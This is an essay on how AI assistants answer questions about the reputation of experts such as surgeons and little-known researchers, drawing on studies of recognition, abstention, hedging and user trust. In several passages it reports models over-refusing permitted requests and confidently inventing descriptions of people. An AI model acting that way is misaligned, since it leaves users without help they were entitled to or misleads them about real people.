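An assistant that handles this badly can harm the person it describes as well as the user. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) describes the wrong done to a speaker when a hearer gives her less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice. A model that lacks information about a researcher isn't prejudiced against her in this sense, but if it responds by warning the user to be careful, she still loses credibility through no fault of her own. Such warnings would also affect some groups more than others, given the gaps in recognition by gender and region that Liu and colleagues found among physicists.

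Fricker's account concerns too little credibility, but *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that credibility can be a finite good, so people can be wronged through too much of it as well as too little. This applies well to a short list of recommendations. If five surgeons have equally good records and an assistant calls one of them the best, the other four may lose patients, even though the assistant has not falsely accused them of anything. Praise is excessive when it goes beyond the evidence. If a famous surgeon has the best results for an operation, an assistant can report them without giving her too much credit.

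### When a missing record is evidence

A missing record counts against someone only if a true claim about them would probably have left a record. If 99 per cent of licensed surgeons appear in an official register and no unlicensed ones do, a missing entry is 100 times as likely for a surgeon without a licence as for one with a licence. An assistant should tell the user about a missing entry like this after checking the spelling, any former names and the jurisdiction.

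If a model fails to recognise 90 per cent of honest researchers and 90 per cent of dishonest ones, its failure to recognise a researcher is no evidence of whether she is honest. Models often fail to recognise even famous people. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, most of the 140 models failed to recognise about three in ten of the researchers with at least 10,000 citations. Li and Shi give the example of Johnny Ho, who won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics and co-founded the AI search company Perplexity. His recognition score was 0.28, while Perplexity's was 0.89.

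An assistant should be equally cautious about favorable evidence. Finding no retracted papers by a little-known researcher is only weak evidence that her work is sound, because perhaps nobody has looked closely at it.

### Do models admit that they don't know someone?

Li and Shi told each of 36 models to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise a name. One group often did so, while another never did and always gave a confident description. About a third of all answers that were not refusals contained no specific, correct fact about the person, tool or other subject.

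Three of the strongest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely claimed to know invented people. When asked which of two names they knew more about, they chose an invented name over a real one they knew in only one of 684 pairs. They more often failed to acknowledge a name they knew. In 14 to 23 per cent of pairs where a model had elsewhere shown that it knew one of the names, it said it recognised neither. A strong model's "I don't know this person" is therefore usually safer than a weak model's biography, but it may not accurately reflect what the model knows. Both tests also gave the models an explicit way to say they didn't know, which an ordinary request such as "tell me about Dr Patel" does not.

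Declining more often can reduce false descriptions, but a model can also decline too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge about many kinds of subject, compared two small models that each described 38.8 per cent of the subjects correctly. The one that declined more often gave false descriptions of 30 per cent, while the other gave false descriptions of 58.7 per cent. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions, a rate the paper describes as too high. It recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer tells the user where to find reliable information.

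A model can decline to describe something and still invent facts about related things. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 answers in which models had declined to describe things that don't exist. In 23 of these, the model went on to make specific claims about related things, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or invented. An assistant that doesn't recognise Dr Patel should therefore not add, from memory, that her clinic pioneered the operation.

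### Do users act on stated uncertainty?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to general questions. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, less satisfied with the wrong ones and least satisfied with the refusals, although they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the correct ones. A developer that tunes a model on users' ratings could therefore teach it to guess rather than refuse.

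Giving a reason, such as a lack of information, raised participants' satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Participants also didn't rate the remaining answers as more accurate when an assistant sometimes declined, so an assistant can't count on gaining credibility by being selective. Refusals had no significant effect on participants' overall opinion of the assistant, though. The participants weren't choosing a surgeon, and people might value an honest refusal more when a mistake could injure them.

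Having an answer available can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The AI advice was almost always wrong by design. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

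In a later experiment without payments for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without advice. They regained only a little of their caution when they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Because the advice was deliberately bad, the experiments don't show that relying on assistants is usually a mistake. But they suggest that seeing a surgeon's name on the screen could lead a patient to end a search they would otherwise have continued.

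Expressing doubt can counteract this if the doubt is about answers that are actually wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley showed 210 people recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces on a partner's instructions. When participants could not see the board and the AI used its usual messages, they accepted 78 per cent of its wrong choices. They accepted 36 per cent when the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong choices, and they still accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones.

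The researchers could place those doubts well because they knew which choices were wrong. When they placed them according to the model's measured uncertainty, the doubts could do more harm than good. The hedges that models add spontaneously also match errors poorly. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64 per cent of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2 per cent of unhedged answers, and three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge.

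An assistant that cannot verify a reputation can report which records it searched and what was missing. The user can check both, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on its own sense of certainty.

### The available responses

The table compares seven ways to respond to a request for an expert or an opinion about one.

| Response | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name famous people | Quick, and the people are usually real | Fame replaces quality, and the same few people gain each time |
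| State criteria first | The user can change them before seeing any names | Takes longer, and the criteria may favour prominent people |
| Attribute the judgement | The user can see who is praising whom, and why | Copied or paid praise can look like wide agreement |
| Search for records | Finds people the model can't recall | Records may be incomplete or belong to a namesake |
| Widen the pool | Gives less prominent people a chance | Without good records, may add unsuitable or invented people |
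| State that the evidence is thin | Discourages false confidence | Users may ignore it or hold it against the person |
| Decline | Avoids a false claim | Leaves the user without help |

An assistant should name famous people when the user asks for them, as in "Who is the best-known living physicist?" For most other requests, the easiest improvement is to attribute claims about a person's reputation to a source. A user can check "She won her professional society's 2024 prize for knee surgery" but not "She is widely regarded as a leading surgeon." Attribution works less well for accusations, because repeating someone else's false accusation can still ruin a reputation and may be defamatory.

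Several of these responses work best together. For example, an assistant can use stated criteria to guide a search of records. Refusing altogether makes sense mainly when the assistant can't establish who the person is, or when the only material is an unsupported accusation. Refusals are also an unreliable safeguard, because the models in LLMScholarBench often refused at first but answered when asked again.

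### "Who is the best surgeon for this operation near me?"

A weak answer to a patient looking for a surgeon would be "Dr Patel is widely regarded as the leading surgeon in your area and has outstanding results." Here the assistant assumes which operation the patient needs and where they live, gives no source for the praise, and mentions results it may never have seen. Replying "I can't recommend doctors" is safer for the developer but not much better for the patient.

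The assistant should first ask which operation the patient needs and how far she can travel, unless she has already said. It should then look for licensed surgeons who perform that operation and check how often they do it, along with any published results that account for how ill their patients were. Ratings and fees are easier to find but can't replace this information. Gillani and Baig gave their models invented profiles that varied in eight details, from ratings to the availability of remote appointments, but none of the eight showed how patients fared after treatment.

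If the assistant finds no surgical outcomes it can compare, it might answer: "I found four licensed surgeons within 30 miles who do this operation. Two publish how many they did last year (85 and 60). I found no outcomes that would let me rank the four, so I've listed them by distance. All four have high patient ratings, but the reviews are mostly about waiting times. You could ask each surgeon how often they do this operation and how often patients like you have complications."

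The patient still has work to do, and her family doctor may be able to help, having seen how other patients recovered. If good comparable results exist, the assistant should rank the surgeons by them and state the ranking plainly, because hedging a well-supported answer is also a mistake. If the symptoms suggest an emergency, the patient needs the nearest hospital that can treat her rather than a comparison of surgeons.

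### "Is this little-known researcher trustworthy?"

One weak answer is "There is little information about her online, so treat her work with caution", which treats obscurity as a reason for suspicion. The opposite answer, "She is a respected researcher with a strong record", may be entirely made up.

The question is also unclear. It could be about whether she is honest, is competent, is right about a particular finding, or would be a good supervisor. Someone who has just read one of her papers mostly needs to know whether its conclusion is sound, and an assistant can often help with that without judging her character.

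The assistant should first match the researcher to a university page and a list of papers, taking care not to confuse her with someone of the same name. It can then check for corrections or retractions, who funded the work, and whether other scientists can examine the data. A successful replication by a group with no ties to her is stronger evidence than a dozen citations from her collaborators.

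A better answer might read: "The university's staff page and six papers match the person you describe. I found no retractions, but that is weak evidence that the work is sound, because few people seem to have examined it. The main result comes from one study of 40 patients, and I found no attempt to repeat it. The result is preliminary, as it would be if someone famous had published it. None of this is a reason to doubt her honesty."

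A developer can test an assistant by giving it the same study with and without a Nobel laureate's name on it. If the model rates the study as more reliable with the name, its output should explain what the laureate's record adds. A long history of results that others have repeated would be a good reason, but fame alone would not.

A user who wants to hire or work with the researcher needs evidence that no publication list contains, which her former colleagues and students can provide. Developers' privacy rules rightly limit how far an assistant should search into her personal life for such evidence.

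### Objections to cautious answers

A general warning attached to every answer is useless because it can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. A specific statement such as "I found no published results for this surgeon" is more useful, since the patient can ask for those results. Warnings should also be rare enough that people notice them, as Nahar and colleagues' results on frequent refusals suggest.

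An assistant that declines to answer may also send people back to the sources where fame counts most. Some evidence for this comes from AVA, an assistant that answers questions using World Bank reports. It is designed to decline when its documents are insufficient, explain why and suggest where to look. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports that many of the 20 users interviewed valued this, and one called "I don't know" half of the answer. But another warned that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Someone searching there for a surgeon could be led to the clinics with the best marketing. A partial answer with a link to the official register gives the user less reason to leave. Better records also help, because AVA declined far fewer questions after its developers added more documents.

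Widening the pool of candidates may replace the public's preferences with the model's, but this is much less of a problem when the user can see and change the selection rule. A rule such as "every licensed surgeon within 30 miles who does this operation, in random order" leaves little room for the model's preferences. If the user's criteria already point to one person, the assistant should name only that person.

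The hardest objection to rebut is that even a careful answer has great influence when millions of people receive it. If 100,000 patients get the same three surgeons' names, a warning that the evidence is thin does nothing to spread the patients among other surgeons. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that many will act on the names despite the warning.

Sensible criteria can have the same effect. If every assistant ranks surgeons by how many operations they perform, the busiest will attract more patients, perform even more operations and rank higher the next year. This may partly benefit patients, if practice improves results, but it would also make it harder for a skilled newcomer to get started.

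Choosing at random among equally suitable people would ease both problems. But two neighbours with the same knee problem could then get different lists, so the assistant should say that the choice is random.
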